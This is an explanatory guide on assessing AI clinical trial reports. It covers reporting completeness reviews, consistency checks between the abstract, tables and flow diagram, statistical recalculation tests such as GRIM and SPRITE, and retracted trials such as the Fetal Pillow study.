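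### Comparing the reviews

The table shows the share of reports that satisfied each item in the three later reviews. "Low" means the team listed the item as relatively poorly reported.

| Detail | 65 trials, 2020–2022 | 19 primary care trials (Zhong and colleagues) | 74 reports on generative AI (Ko and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 100% | 100% | 99% |
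| What the AI produced | 100% | 79% | 95% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 74% | 51% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | Low | 11% | 36% |
| Eligibility criteria for input data | Low | 26% | 4% |
| Handling of poor-quality input | Low | 11% | 0% |

How often trials report a given item varies widely, partly because the trials differ and partly because the teams scored them differently, but the ranking of items from most to least reported is fairly stable. Researchers nearly always explain what their AI is for, and they often leave out what another team would need to repeat the trial or to learn where the AI failed. Ko and colleagues mention an earlier review of eye-care trials, which found that no trial reported performance errors.

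### Why a high score can hide important gaps

A report with the median score of 90% lacks about five of the 51 items. Those five could be the algorithm's version, access to the AI, access to the protocol, the handling of poor-quality input and the analysis of errors. Without them, nobody could repeat the trial or tell how often the AI had failed.

This can happen because every item has the same weight, so mentioning AI in the title or abstract counts as much as identifying the version. Only 14 of the 51 items are AI items, so a report could omit all of them and still score 73%.

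The team that scored the 65 trials counted items that did not apply to a trial as met, whereas Ko and colleagues left them out of the calculation. Suppose four of the 14 AI items don't apply to a trial and its report covers five of the other ten. The report scores 50% by Ko and colleagues' method (five of ten) and 64% by the other (nine of 14). The choice of method can affect many trials, since Shahzad and colleagues found that five items on their list were inapplicable to more than 85% of the trials.

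Reporting rates depend on whether partial answers count. Only 12% of the generative AI reports covered every element of the item on how researchers acquired and selected the input data. When Ko and colleagues gave credit for each element separately, the average was 46%. They derived the elements from CONSORT-AI's own explanations, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated their scoring questions and that another team's questions could produce different results. The 65-trial team also generally required complete answers, but it made an exception for the item on naming the type of model in the title or abstract, because so many abstracts left this out.

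Plana and colleagues used 11 of the 14 AI items. The three they left out clarify existing CONSORT items, such as the eligibility criteria for participants, and researchers usually report them well. Without those three, Zhong and colleagues' overall figure would have been 57% rather than 65%.

For these reasons, the drop from 90% in the 65-trial review to 49% in the review by Ko and colleagues does not show that reporting got worse between 2022 and 2026. Reviewers will learn more from the rates for individual items, if they use the review whose trials are most similar to the one they are checking. That would be the review by Ko and colleagues for a patient-facing chatbot, and the 65-trial review for a polyp detector.

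### How much weight to give an omission

When a manuscript omits a detail that most reports also omit, that is no reason to suspect concealment. A peer reviewer can ask for the detail, and a missing version number, for example, is often easy to supply. A more pointed question is warranted when nearly every other report includes the detail. Judging by all three later reviews, it would be very unusual for a report never to state in its title or abstract what the AI is for.

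Most of the 65 reports did not identify the algorithm's version, so a hospital that buys one of those products today cannot tell whether it is getting the software that the researchers tested. Knowing how common this omission is helps a reviewer judge what to infer about the authors, but it does not make the trial easier to interpret.

Reviewers also can't use these rates to estimate the chance that a trial is untrustworthy, because none of these teams compared how often untrustworthy and sound trials omit details.

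### Scores assume that the report is true

All of these teams checked whether a detail was in the report, not whether the detail was correct. Plana and colleagues separately assessed risk of bias and rated it high in seven of their 41 trials, but such ratings also rely on the report being accurate.

A completeness score can miss unclear participant numbers, as it would in one of the 65 trials. The abstract of *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Nursing* (Hong, Cheng and Zheng, 2021) describes a randomised trial of 447 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with results at 4 and 12 months, and then a randomised trial of 101 patients who followed a nine-month online programme. It does not explain whether these are two separate trials or the second is part of the first. Someone scoring the abstract for completeness would find a number of participants, but checking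 its consistency would require asking the authors which number belongs to the trial they are reporting.

The surveys also show little about how well researchers describe control groups. Zhong and colleagues classified the comparator as usual care in 18 of their 19 trials, but none of the items they scored covers what that care consisted of. Ko and colleagues assessed the comparator only as part of two broader items, so their percentages don't show how often the control group description was the missing part.

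## Comparing the figures in the abstract, text, tables and flow diagram

A trial report gives its main numbers in the abstract, the results, a table, the participant flow diagram and often the discussion. These numbers should agree, or the authors should explain why they differ. Anyone can check this with the paper and a calculator.

### Listing the key figures

The reader first records each key figure from every place it appears. The key figures are the numbers randomised and analysed in each arm, the primary outcome in each arm, the difference or ratio between the arms with its confidence interval and p value, and the harms. Copying the noun next to each number ("participants", "users", "completers") helps, because many apparent contradictions arise when the numbers count different groups.

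Take an invented trial in which researchers randomise 240 people with depression to a chatbot or a self-help booklet. A participant counts as a responder if their symptom score halves within eight weeks. The reader's list might look like this:

| Figure (chatbot, booklet) | Abstract | Text | Results table | Flow diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised | 120, 120 | 240 in all | – | 120, 120 |
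| Analysed | – | "All randomised participants" | 118, 119 | 118, 119 |
| Responders | 62%, 48% | – | 74/118 (63%), 57/119 (48%) | – |
| Difference | 14 points | 18 points (discussion) | 15 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 27) | – |
| p value | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |
| Serious harms | None | – | None | One chatbot user left after a hospital admission |

Only the figures in the first row match throughout. The reader tries to reconcile the other rows, starting with the participant counts because the percentages depend on them.

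### Following participants through the flow diagram

According to the diagram, the researchers screened 412 people, excluded 172 and randomised 240. In the chatbot arm, nine people never opened the chatbot and two did not complete the final questionnaire. In the booklet arm, one person did not complete the questionnaire.

The reader checks the flow diagram by adding and subtracting at each stage. Subtracting 172 from 412 leaves 240, which matches the two arms of 120. Subtracting those without a final questionnaire leaves 118 and 119, which matches the numbers analysed. The diagram is therefore consistent, but the phrase "all randomised participants" in the text is wrong by three people unless the researchers estimated the missing scores.

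The nine people who never opened the chatbot stay in the count. Most trials use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps people in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the treatment. A reader who also subtracts the nine will get 109 and wrongly suspect an error. If the researchers had analysed only those 109, that would be a bigger problem, because people who open a chatbot may be more motivated than the average person given a booklet.

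A correct flow diagram can look wrong for other reasons. The counts for each reason for exclusion may add up to more than the number of people excluded, since one person can fail two criteria. The number of completed questionnaires can rise between visits if someone misses the four-week visit but returns at eight weeks. But the number randomised is fixed once recruitment ends. If the diagram shows 240 people randomised and the table of baseline characteristics includes 236, the authors need to account for the other four.

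The diagram also shows the disagreement about harms. Trial rules usually count a hospital admission as a serious adverse event whatever caused it, so "none" is wrong as it stands. The researchers may have counted only harms they thought the chatbot caused, in which case they should say so.

### Finding the denominator

The abstract gives a 62% response rate for the chatbot and the table gives 63%. The table's figure is 74 responders out of 118, or 62.7%. Dividing the same 74 by all 120 people randomised gives 61.7%, which matches the abstract. In the booklet arm, 57 out of 119 is 47.9% and 57 out of 120 is 47.5%, and both round to 48%. So the abstract and table use different denominators, which also explains why the difference between arms is 14 points (p = 0.03) in the abstract and 15 points (p = 0.02) in the table.

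Dividing by 120 counts the three people with missing scores as non-responders. This is a common and reasonable choice, but researchers should state it and use the same main analysis throughout.

Missing participants don't explain the 18-point difference in the discussion. Even if both missing chatbot users had responded and the missing booklet user had not, the response rates would be 76 and 57 out of 120, a difference of 15.8 points. The confidence interval of 2 to 27 doesn't fit either, because an ordinary interval for a difference between percentages is roughly symmetrical and the middle of this one is 14.5. The authors may have left in a number from an old draft, or taken it from an adjusted analysis or another time point. A peer reviewer can ask which analysis produced the 18 points.

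A reader can also estimate a missing denominator when a paper gives a count and a percentage. For example, if a paper reports a count of 74 as 62%, the unrounded percentage is between 61.5% and just under 62.5%. Dividing 74 by those limits gives 120.3 and 118.4, so the denominator must be 119 or 120. A percentage reported to more decimal places gives a narrower range.

Confusing percentages with percentage points causes another false alarm. The chatbot produced about 14 more responders per 100 people, and 74 responders is also 30% more than 57. An abstract that reports "30% more responders" and a table that reports "14 points" can therefore both be right.

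### Three small mismatches in papers about research integrity

Researchers who study the reliability of published trials make these slips too. *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the results that AI researchers post in registries with those they publish in journals. It counts 488 publications and reports that 181 of them, or 37.63%, came out within a year of the trial's start. But 181 is 37.09% of 488, and 37.63% requires a denominator of 481. The cumulative percentages for two, three and four years (56.34%, 70.48% and 78.59%) also require 481, so this is not a typing error in one number.

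The main text has no explanation for the missing seven publications. They may have lacked a usable date, or the researchers may have divided by the wrong total, since 481 is also the sum of the paper's counts of trials with published results (380) and trials with results in a registry (101). A careful reader would look for an answer in the figures and supplement before writing to the authors. The effect is only half a percentage point, and journal publication was much faster than registry posting with either denominator.

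In the second case, a table footnote does explain the mismatch. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examined the registration of 188 COVID-19 trials. In the abstract, 91% of trials reported a registration number in the "primary study report", but in the table it is 165 trials, or 88%. The 91% includes six unpublished trials, which bring the total to 171 of 188. The footnote defines the primary study report of an unpublished trial as its registry record, which always has a registration number.

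The same paper also gives two percentages that don't match their counts. Pscheidl and colleagues asked the researchers behind 31 trials about missing or inconsistent details and write that "21 of 31 (71%)" did not respond or were unavailable. But 21 of 31 is 68%, and 22 of 31 is 71%. The replies settled the status of nine trials, which leaves 22, so the percentage is probably right and the count wrong. For a second group of authors, the paper gives 11 of 13 as 77%, when it is 85%. In that case the count seems to be right and the percentage wrong.

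The third paper, *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), comes from the team that built INSPECT-SR. The team tried 72 candidate checks on 95 trials. One check was whether the statistical tests of outcomes were correct. The results section gives the share of trials that failed or possibly failed this check as 21%, and the discussion gives it as 20%. The difference is one trial at most, since 20 of 95 is 21% and 19 of 95 is 20%. The authors may just have rounded loosely in the discussion. They also print 60 of 95 as 64%, when it is 63%.

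Another apparent inconsistency in that paper comes from rounding. The abstract reports some concerns about the authenticity of 25% of the trials and serious concerns about 6%, which add up to 31%, but the summary of key findings gives 32% for the two combined. The counts are 24 and 6 out of 95 trials, and 30 out of 95 is 31.6%. Adding rounded percentages often produces a gap of one point, so it is better to add the counts.

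None of these slips affects a conclusion.

### Patients, clinicians, cases and images

AI trials often count several different things. Suppose researchers randomise 40 doctors to work with or without a chatbot, and each doctor diagnoses six written cases. The trial has 40 participants, six cases and 240 diagnoses, 120 in each arm. An abstract that gives only "n = 240" makes this look like a trial of 240 patients, when no patients took part. The reader can check the total by multiplying doctors by cases. If the results table has 231 diagnoses, the doctors did not complete nine of the diagnoses, and the authors should report which arm those doctors were in.

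Results can also change units from one part of a paper to another. Suppose endoscopists using AI examine 500 patients and find a total of 300 polyps in 180 of them. That is 0.6 polyps per patient, with at least one polyp found in 36% of patients. Both figures are correct, but AI could raise the first without changing the second by revealing extra polyps in patients where one would have been found anyway.

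He, Yang and colleagues matched 26 trials to 28 publications, because some trials had more than one. In their abstract, they report selective reporting in "53.6% of cases", which means 15 of the 28 pairs of trial and publication, not 53.6% of trials. Elsewhere they call the 28 pairs "28 discrepancies". A reader who writes down what each number on the list counts will notice such shifts.

### Accuracy on a test set

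Before a trial, developers usually measure an AI's accuracy on a test set, a stored collection of cases with known answers. A report of the trial may mention this result, and readers can easily mistake it for a finding of the trial. An abstract might report that researchers randomised 600 patients and that the AI was 94% accurate, even though the 94% comes from 2,000 stored images and the trial measured something else, such as how quickly patients got treatment.

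Readers can check whether an accuracy figure comes from the trial by looking for its denominator in the flow diagram. If the denominator can't be derived from the number of people randomised, the figure is not a trial result. A test set has no control arm, so even a correct accuracy figure of 94% from one doesn't show that patients do better when their doctors use the AI.

This confusion contributed to the retraction of a meta-analysis of AI for people with diabetes by Alhalafi, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025, *Retraction*). According to the notice, the paper presented eight studies as randomised trials, but all eight were systematic reviews, validation studies or AI modelling studies. The editors wrote that the paper's risk ratios and confidence intervals could not have come from these studies, and cited "data fabrication" among their reasons. A reader could have found the problem by checking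 whether the eight studies had two arms to compare.

### Preprints and journal versions

Many researchers post a preprint, a version of the paper that no journal has yet reviewed. By the time a journal publishes the trial, they may have added participants or longer follow-up, or redone an analysis at a reviewer's request. News articles and systematic reviews may still cite the older figures. A reader comparing versions should record each version's figures in a separate, dated column. Some changes are expected, but a different primary outcome needs an explanation, as does a different number randomised if recruitment had closed before the preprint appeared.

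*Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* gives some evidence of how much early reports change. It covers abstract-only reports rather than preprints, and its 77 trials are in inflammatory bowel disease rather than AI. In 62 trials, both versions gave the number of patients randomised to each group, and the numbers differed in 14 of them. In 57, both gave outcome data for each group, and the data differed in 18. The reviewers found no explanation for any of the differences. Their own counts are also inconsistent, because they write that 71 of the 77 full papers reported how many participants completed the study and that nine did not, which makes 80.

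### How often abstracts disagree with their papers

Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, seem to have been the first to check whether readers could verify the data in an abstract from the rest of the paper. They took 44 research articles published in 1996 or 1997 from each of six prominent general medical journals and looked in the body of each article for every piece of information in its abstract. They ignored differences due to proper rounding. In 104 of the 264 articles (39%), the abstract included information that differed from the body or was missing from it. The rate ranged from 18% to 68% across the six journals.

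In 29 of those 104 articles, the only fault was that some information appeared only in the abstract. The other 75, or 28% of the sample, contained at least one contradiction. Many were minor, as when one abstract described "42 consecutive patients" although the researchers had approached 44 and two had declined. Others were more serious, such as a 15-year survival rate of 48% in the abstract and 58% in the text. The method was fairly reliable. When a second examiner rechecked 42 of the articles, the two examiners agreed on 38.

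In an earlier experiment, Pitkin and Branagan found that giving authors specific instructions about accuracy in abstracts did not prevent these errors. Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journal staff would have to check abstracts line by line.

Later reviews give higher and lower figures, partly because they count different things. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, gathered 17 studies and found a median inconsistency rate of 39%, ranging from 4% to 78%. But 11 of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with papers published later, sometimes years later, so the median is a poor guide to how often papers disagree with their own abstracts. The highest figure comes from a study of cancer conference abstracts, 78% of which gave a different number of participants analysed from the later paper. One of the six studies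 that compared papers with their own abstracts covered 400 psychology articles, used much the same definition as Pitkin and colleagues, and found faults in 13%.

Nascimento, Ostelo and colleagues (2021), in *Do not make clinical decisions based on abstracts of healthcare research*, reviewed 22 studies covering 2,025 randomised trials and 551 systematic reviews. Results and conclusions were the least consistent parts of the abstracts. However, many of the 22 studies measured spin, the presentation of results as more favourable than they are, which can occur even when every number in an abstract is correct.

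Some of the review's percentages are also unsound. Within cancer research, it reports rates of inconsistency from 10% to 84%. The 84% comes from a study that found an odds ratio of 5.2 between non-significant results and spin. Nascimento and colleagues turned this into a percentage by dividing 5.2 by 6.2. But an odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, so it can't show how common that thing is overall. The review also gives two end dates for its literature search, February 2019 in the abstract and March 2019 in the methods.

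More recent studies are small and cover narrow fields. *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles* examined a convenience sample of 55 observational studies in children's orthopaedics, published from 2018 to 2022. In 39 of them (71%), the full text contained inclusion or exclusion criteria that were not in the abstract, which is to be expected because abstracts are short. The abstract and the text gave different numbers for the patients or their disease in only six (11%). The sample included no randomised trials.

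*Analysis of P Values in the Abstract Compared With the Main Text* (Milan, Woolley and colleagues, 2025) looked at 61 trials of stem cell treatment for knee arthritis. Of the 213 p values in the abstracts, 79% were statistically significant, compared with 54% of the 1,935 in the main texts. Six abstracts left out the primary outcome. These abstracts could pass every arithmetical check and still mislead, so a reader should look for key figures that are missing from the abstract as well as for ones that differ. P values close to the 0.05 threshold may also be wrong. *Believability of relative risks and odds ratios in abstracts* recalculated 23 of these that were reported as significant and found four errors.

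None of these studies measured how often AI trials contain such faults. Judging by the ones that compared papers with their abstracts and looked for faulty data, roughly a tenth to two-fifths of papers have at least one fault, so a single small mismatch is weak evidence against a trial.

Several unexplained mismatches in one paper deserve more attention than a single one. Two of the candidate checks that Wilkinson and colleagues tested closely resemble the comparison described here. One was for discrepancies between figures, tables and text, and the other was for internal consistency in the results. Assessors more often doubted the authenticity of trials that failed either check, but the same assessors applied the checks before giving their overall opinion, so the failures may have caused the doubts.

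### Corrected figures in AI papers and elsewhere

Errors in published figures can have ordinary causes. In April 2025 the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* issued a *Correction* (2025) to an analysis of how often researchers disclose the results of AI studies in health care. The paper had reported that researchers disclosed results within three years of completion for 93 of 357 trials (26.1%). The corrected figure is 41 of 136 (30.1%) and covers only trials completed before 2021. The original denominator apparently included trials that had finished less than three years earlier. Both percentages were calculated correctly, so a reader could have found the error only by checking whether all 357 trials belonged in the denominator.

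Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Correction*, fixed an error in the abstract of their randomised trial of a health care robot. The abstract gave the allocation ratio as 1:1:1, which implies three groups, but the trial had four. Outside AI, *Error in Abstract* (2025) corrects a trial of telephone-based rehabilitation after breast cancer. Its abstract reported 114 patients in the intervention group instead of 144.

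Before raising a mismatch with the authors, a reader should check the journal's website for a correction. After the disclosure analysis was corrected, the journal sent the new version to PubMed Central and other repositories, but a PDF downloaded earlier will still have the old percentage.

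## Recalculating the reported statistics

A paper can report a figure consistently throughout and still be wrong, because the figure is impossible for a group of the stated size. Readers can find many such errors without the patient data by recalculating one statistic from others in the same paper. Authors round the figures they publish, so a recalculation gives a range of possible values, and only a reported figure outside that range needs an explanation.

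Each test also works only under certain conditions, and a reader who ignores them will find errors that aren't there. Many of the candidate checks that Wilkinson and colleagues tested were hard to understand or carry out, and they think this may have made their assessors too sceptical of some trials.

### Percentages and accuracy tables

A percentage of people has to correspond to a whole number of people. Sensitivity, for example, is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies. If 25 patients have the disease, each accounts for 4 percentage points, so sensitivity can be 84% (21 patients) or 88% (22 patients), but not 87%.

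The reader should look for another denominator before calling 87% an error. If the AI couldn't process two of the 25 scans, it may have found 20 of the remaining 23 cases, which is 87%. If three radiologists each read all 25 scans with the AI's help, they may have been right in 65 of 75 readings, which is also 87%. The denominator is also larger if a language model answered each case several times. A percentage estimated by a statistical model, such as one adjusted for age, may not match any count.

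The test is more useful for small subgroups because it loses power as groups grow. With 100 or more people, every whole-number percentage is possible, and with 1,000 or more, so is every percentage with one decimal place. In the trial of heart scans, cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of 1,740 AI measurements, and the test could not have detected an error in that percentage.

Sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears) can also be turned back into counts. Suppose the authors tested an AI on 200 patients, 25 of them with the disease, and report a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 92%. Since 88% of 25 is 22 and 92% of 175 is 161, subtraction gives the rest of the table:

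| | Disease | No disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI positive | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| AI negative | 3 | 161 | 164 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The other accuracy figures follow from these counts. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 22 out of 36, or 61%. The negative predictive value is 161 out of 164, or 98%, and overall accuracy is 183 out of 200, or 91.5%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. A reported accuracy of 95% would therefore be impossible here, whatever the group sizes.

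A reported positive predictive value of 85% would not fit this table either, but it might not be a mistake. Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, and 85% would be right in a clinic where a third of patients had it. Authors sometimes calculate the value for such a population, and they should say so when they do.

In larger groups, rounding leaves several possible tables. With 1,750 healthy patients instead of 175, a specificity of 92% would fit any count from 1,602 to 1,618, so the reader has to repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest counts. Sometimes the sensitivity and specificity don't come from the same table. Many AI tools produce a probability, and authors may report the sensitivity at one cut-off and the specificity at another. In endoscopy, they may calculate sensitivity per polyp and specificity per patient.

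### Means and standard deviations of whole-number scores

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) applies the same reasoning to averages. If each of 28 participants has a whole-number score, the scores must add up to a whole number. A mean of 3.47 would need a total of 3.47 × 28, or 97.16. The nearest possible totals, 97 and 98, give means of 3.46 and 3.50, so 28 whole-number scores cannot have a mean of 3.47.

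With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so an arbitrary wrong mean has a 72% chance of failing the GRIM test. With 60 people the chance is 40%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible. For means given to only one decimal, the test is useless with ten or more people. GRIM is therefore mostly useful for pilot trials and small subgroups.

On a questionnaire with several items, each participant's total score is still a whole number, so GRIM works as before. If the reported mean is an average per item instead, the reader has to multiply the number of participants by the number of items. Twenty-eight people answering three items give 84 answers, and a mean of 3.47 is still impossible because 291/84 rounds to 3.46 and 292/84 rounds to 3.48. With a fourth item there are 112 answers, and a mean of 3.47 is possible because 389/112 rounds to 3.47.

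The most likely innocent cause of a failure is that the mean covers more or fewer participants than the number used in the check. The mean of 3.47 is possible if it covers all 30 people the researchers randomised, not just the 28 who finished, because 104 divided by 30 rounds to 3.47. Means that come from a statistical model, or that include estimates for missing scores, don't have to correspond to a whole-number total.

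The scores must also be whole numbers. The guide to bayesma, a software package that runs several of these tests, includes a simulated trial that fails GRIM because 90 patients have a mean pain score of 4.75. That result would be sound if patients had picked a whole number from 0 to 10, but the guide labels the score as a visual analogue scale, on which patients mark a line that researchers often measure to the nearest millimetre. Scores in centimetres then have one decimal place, so they can add up to 427.5 and give a mean of 4.75.

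GRIMMER extends the test to standard deviations. Suppose ten whole-number scores have a mean of 3.5, so they add up to 35. A standard deviation of 1.13 would require their squares to add up to 134. That is impossible, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so scores with an odd total must have squares with an odd total. The nearest possible totals are 133 and 135, which give standard deviations of 1.08 and 1.18.

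SPRITE works in the other direction, searching for sets of scores that would produce the reported mean and standard deviation. The reader then judges whether any of them look realistic. Say a trial enrols 40 people who score at least 10 on a depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 27, and the reported mean is 12.0. The standard deviation can't then exceed about 5.5, so SPRITE would find no solution for a reported 6.0. It would find some for 5.0, but in all of them most people score exactly 10 or exactly 27, which would be very odd for a group of patients. This check depends on using the right limits. If the researchers screened people on one day and took the baseline score a week later, some could have dropped below 10.

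In *Systematic Reviews and Corrections and Retractions*, Wilkinson describes a since-retracted trial from outside AI that reported Apgar scores, which are whole-number ratings of a newborn's condition. GRIM and GRIMMER showed that some of the means and variances were impossible for groups of that size. On several outcomes, the effect estimates were also almost identical to those of another trial by the same team, which is harder to explain as a typing error.

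### p values and confidence intervals

An estimate, its confidence interval and its p value contain overlapping information, so a reader can calculate the p value from the other two. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate (the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one trial to the next). Suppose the difference between two arms is 2.0 points with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5:

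- The interval is 3.0 points wide, and 3.0 divided by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.77.
- The difference of 2.0 is 2.6 standard errors from zero.
- A spreadsheet or online calculator converts 2.6 standard errors into a two-sided p value of about 0.009.

Because all three figures are rounded, the p value could be anything from 0.006 to 0.014, so a reported 0.01 is consistent with them but 0.04 is not. In a small trial, the multiplier should come from the t distribution and is somewhat larger than 1.96.

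Ratios need one more step, because their intervals are symmetrical only after taking logarithms. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The logarithms of the limits are −0.43 and 0.17, so the standard error is 0.15 and p is about 0.40. We can also check the interval against the rates. If the two arms were about equal in size, 1.55 and 1.76 cancers per 1,000 women correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. Those counts imply an interval from 0.65 to 1.19, which is almost identical to the published one.

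In the same trial, two different p values for one result can both be correct. The main test compares 0.88 with 1.20, the limit for "at most 20% worse", which gives a one-sided p value of about 0.02. Comparing 0.88 with 1 gives 0.40, so both values could appear in the paper's tables without either being wrong.

When authors give only means and standard deviations, the reader can redo the t-test. For example, two arms of 60 people might have mean scores of 12.4 (standard deviation 4.1) and 10.9 (standard deviation 4.3). The standard error of the difference is the square root of 4.1²/60 + 4.3²/60, which is 0.77. The difference of 1.5 is 1.96 standard errors, so p is about 0.053.

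A reported p of 0.04 is compatible with the table once rounding is taken into account. The means could really be 12.449 and 10.850, and the standard deviations could be slightly smaller than printed. Trying the extremes gives p values from about 0.037 to 0.074, so a reported 0.04 doesn't show that the value was nudged under the usual threshold of 0.05. A reported 0.003 is outside this range and therefore incompatible with the table.

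Even a p-value of 0.003 could be correct if the researchers ran a different analysis. Many trialists adjust the final score for the score at the start, which removes some of the variation between people. If the two scores correlated at about 0.76, this adjustment alone would bring p down to 0.003. That correlation is high but plausible, particularly over a short trial. The reader should check the methods for an adjusted analysis before writing to the authors, who should be able to supply the unadjusted result.

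Confusing standard deviations with standard errors causes much bigger discrepancies. The standard errors of the two means in this example are 0.53 and 0.56. If the authors had labelled these "SD", the recalculated difference would be about 15 standard errors instead of 1.96, and p would be close to zero. A standard deviation several times smaller than in other trials using the same questionnaire suggests this mistake.

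When a paper reports percentages, the reader converts them back to counts and tests the counts. In the invented chatbot trial, 74 of 118 participants responded in one group and 57 of 119 in the other. An ordinary chi-squared test gives p = 0.02, and the same test with a continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples, gives p = 0.03. A difference this small between the reported and recalculated p-values usually comes from the choice of test.

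Psychologists often print the test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size and the type of test) and the p value together. A program called statcheck finds these results in a paper and recalculates the p value from the other two numbers. For example, a chi-squared statistic of 3.84 with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.05, so if the paper reports p = 0.004, either the p value or the statistic is wrong. A one-sided test halves the p value and a correction for multiple comparisons raises it, so a correct result can look like an error. Medical journals seldom print results in the format that statcheck needs, so readers of AI health trials will usually have to recalculate from the means, counts or intervals.

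### Trials that randomised clinicians or clinics

All the p value calculations so far assume that participants provide independent information. In a cluster-randomised trial they don't, so these calculations give p values that are too small.

The correction uses the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike patients in the same cluster are. With 11 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.5, which is what the researchers in the Kenyan trial planned for. The correction multiplies standard errors by the square root of the design effect, which increases them by 22% in this case.

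Suppose each arm has 30 clinicians who each treat 11 patients, and 132 of 330 patients recover with AI support compared with 107 of 330 without it. A reader who ignores the clustering by clinician gets p = 0.04, but accounting for the design effect gives about 0.10. If the authors report 0.10, they are right and the reader's recalculation is wrong. A reported value of 0.04 may mean that the authors ignored the clustering themselves, which is a real flaw that peer reviewers often ask about. Several diagnoses by one doctor, or several scans of one patient, need the same adjustment.

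Adjustment can change estimates as well as p values. In the Kenyan trial, the raw failure rates imply an odds ratio of 1.10, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77. Readers can't reproduce 0.77 from the published percentages and shouldn't expect to. Clustering doesn't affect GRIM or the test for possible percentages, which depend only on counting.

### Baseline tables

Trialists normally publish a table describing the participants in each arm when the trial began, including characteristics such as age and weight. If they randomised individuals properly, any differences between the arms are due to chance. Testing each characteristic for a difference between the arms should then produce p values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about one in five above 0.8 and one in twenty below 0.05.

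John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, turned this into a test of whether a trial's baseline data are believable. His method recalculates a p value for each characteristic from the means and standard deviations, and combines these into one value for the trial. The randomisation may have failed if the arms differ too much, and someone may have invented the data if the arms are too alike, since people who make up numbers tend to underestimate how much real data vary by chance.

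In one of bayesma's examples, six baseline p values all lie between 0.81 and 0.95. The probability that six independent p values all exceed 0.8 is 0.2^6, or about 1 in 16,000. bayesma's own formula gives about 1 in 23,000, and the software flags the arms as too similar.

That reasoning fails if the characteristics are related. Weight, body mass index and waist size are closely correlated, so arms that happen to match on one tend to match on the others. If the six characteristics amounted to two independent ones, the probability would be 1 in 25, which is unremarkable.

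Skewed data are also a problem, because the usual calculation assumes that values follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. The number of previous hospital visits, for instance, is near zero for most people and very high for a few. In small arms, the p values for such a variable won't be evenly spread. If a variable can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean is a sign of skew.

Rounding alone can make a table of whole-number means seem suspiciously balanced, because the arms look more alike than they are. Suppose two arms of 50 people both have a reported mean body mass index of 25, with a standard deviation of 4. The p-value calculated from these figures is 1. But if the unrounded means were 24.6 and 25.4, it would be 0.32.

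Some designs also break the assumption of pure chance. Many researchers stratify the randomisation to balance the arms on characteristics such as age or clinic. Randomising a few clinics rather than individual patients leaves larger differences between the arms. And among 10,000 honest trials, about one should produce a 1-in-10,000 result.

*Recalculation of the Ashoush et al. trial*, an online reanalysis of an obstetric trial outside AI, shows why it helps to try another denominator first. The categories for parity and for previous preterm delivery added up to 110% in each arm using the number of women who completed the trial, but to exactly 100% using the 106 in the group before losses to follow-up. Changing the denominator did not resolve the discrepancy in the p value for mean birthweight at previous deliveries, which was 0.11 in the paper but below 0.005 when recalculated with either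 number. Rounding is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The trialists may have used a different test, or have had birthweights for only some of the women, so the next step would be to ask them.

### The Fetal Pillow trial

A reader noticed calculation errors and other anomalies in an obstetrics trial more than three years before the journal retracted it. Subrata Seal and colleagues published the randomised trial in the *International Journal of Gynecology and Obstetrics* in 2016. It tested the Fetal Pillow, a balloon that lifts a baby's head out of the mother's pelvis before an emergency caesarean late in labour.

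In March 2020, Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland wrote to the journal about the trial. Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts two papers it said were fine* (2024) reports that his concerns included implausibly large reductions in risk for the mothers, discrepancies in the data between the groups and calculation errors. The journal replied in October that it had investigated everything, and that the authors had conceded some errors in the reported timeline but had otherwise given satisfactory explanations.

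The paper was therefore still part of the evidence when the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assessed the device. NICE recommended the device for standard use in 2022, according to comments that the manufacturer, CooperSurgical, later submitted on NICE's *Balloon disimpaction of the baby's head at emergency caesarean* (2025). Medical Design & Development's *Fetal Pillow Recommended for Use During Cesarean Sections* quotes a company executive as saying the guidance recognised "sufficient data for the safe and effective use" of the device.

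The journal appointed a research integrity editor in 2022 and reopened some older cases. It published an expression of concern about the trial in January 2023 and retracted it in June. The retraction notice cites discrepancies between the article and its retrospective registration, and "a considerable number of inconsistencies in the results". No patient data were available to explain them. The *Journal of Obstetrics and Gynaecology* retracted an earlier, non-randomised study of the device by the same lead author in 2024. Its *Statement of Retraction* cites concerns about data integrity and reports that the authors did not respond to queries.

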